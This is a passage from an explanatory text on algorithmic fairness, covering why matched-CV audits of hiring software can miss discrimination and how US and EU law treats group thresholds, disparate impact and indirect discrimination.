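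$$P(D=1 \mid T=t, A=a) = \sum_x P(D=1 \mid X=x, A=a)\,P(X=x \mid T=t, A=a).$$

The audit checks only the first factor on the right, the chance that someone with a given CV gets an interview. Background also affects the second factor, the chance that an equally talented and ambitious person has such a CV.

Suppose that 60% of talented, ambitious applicants from well-off families have done an internship, compared with 30% of equally talented and ambitious applicants from poor families. The software selects half of the applicants with an internship and a tenth of those without for an interview, regardless of their names, so it passes the audit. Yet the well-off applicants have a 34% chance of an interview (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%), and the poor applicants have a 22% chance.

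Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that experiments that vary only a name can underestimate discrimination, because race and ethnicity affect people's lives in many ways, few of which an experimenter can change so easily. A language model may infer an applicant's background from a school, an address or an expensive hobby. Two CVs that differ only in name contain the same clues, so comparing them cannot show whether the model penalises those clues.

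Software can pass a matched-CV audit and still violate formal equality. If it prefers applicants who use fashionable business phrases, it may treat every pair of names alike while rejecting better workers who write plainly. Journalists cited by Narayanan found this kind of fault when they varied an irrelevant detail by adding a bookshelf to a video interview. A stronger test would use applicants from different backgrounds whose ability to do the job had been measured independently. That could reveal whether the software misjudges present ability, but a test of fair equality would also require knowing how talented and ambitious the applicants are.

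American law gives employers less reason than lenders to run such tests. Black, Bogen and colleagues explain that the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law acts almost entirely on individual complaints. Applicants rejected by software may not know it was used, and they cannot see how it scored anyone else. New York City has a law aimed at discriminatory hiring algorithms, but researchers have mostly studied how well employers comply with it and which weaknesses might explain its limited effect.

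### What the law permits

Equal true positive rates, equalised odds and demographic parity usually require separate thresholds for each group, which American law often forbids. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for a job test, or adjusting the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 2023 the Supreme Court largely ended the consideration of race in university admissions. Lenders regard separate thresholds as disparate treatment, and many also keep group data out of model building altogether. Black, Bogen and colleagues think this is more cautious than the law requires.

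Leaving out the protected attribute is the legally safest choice. Calibration and predictive parity are also relatively safe, as long as they are achieved with a single model and threshold. A developer may still need group data to check whether these two criteria are met.

The legal status of disparate impact is changing. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises many lenders, said in a memo that it would no longer investigate bias on statistical evidence alone. An executive order then suggested that liability for disparate impact "violates our Constitution". Black, Bogen and colleagues reported that by June 2026 the bureau had issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its equal credit regulation.

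The rule changes what the bureau enforces, but it does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself forbids disparate impact. Courts have consistently held that it does. In employment, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the 1991 Act, which an executive order cannot repeal. People who believe an algorithm has harmed them can still sue, but they have to find the evidence that a government examiner might otherwise have looked for.

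EU law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU also lets member states take "positive action" against existing disadvantages, within limits set by its Court of Justice. The court has rejected automatic preference for women in hiring, but it accepts preference for a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as the employer considers each candidate individually.

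In Europe, decisions based on accurate predictions can still be unlawful discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even if their risks differed. Data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and health, which makes it harder to test an algorithm for bias. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such information under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and university admission.

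Social class, the characteristic that matters most in Rawls's ideal, is not a protected characteristic under the main American civil rights laws or the EU's equality directives. Rejecting poor applicants because of disadvantages that come with poverty is therefore usually lawful, unless it also puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. For the same reason, a university generally has more freedom to lower its threshold for applicants from poor families than for applicants of a particular race.
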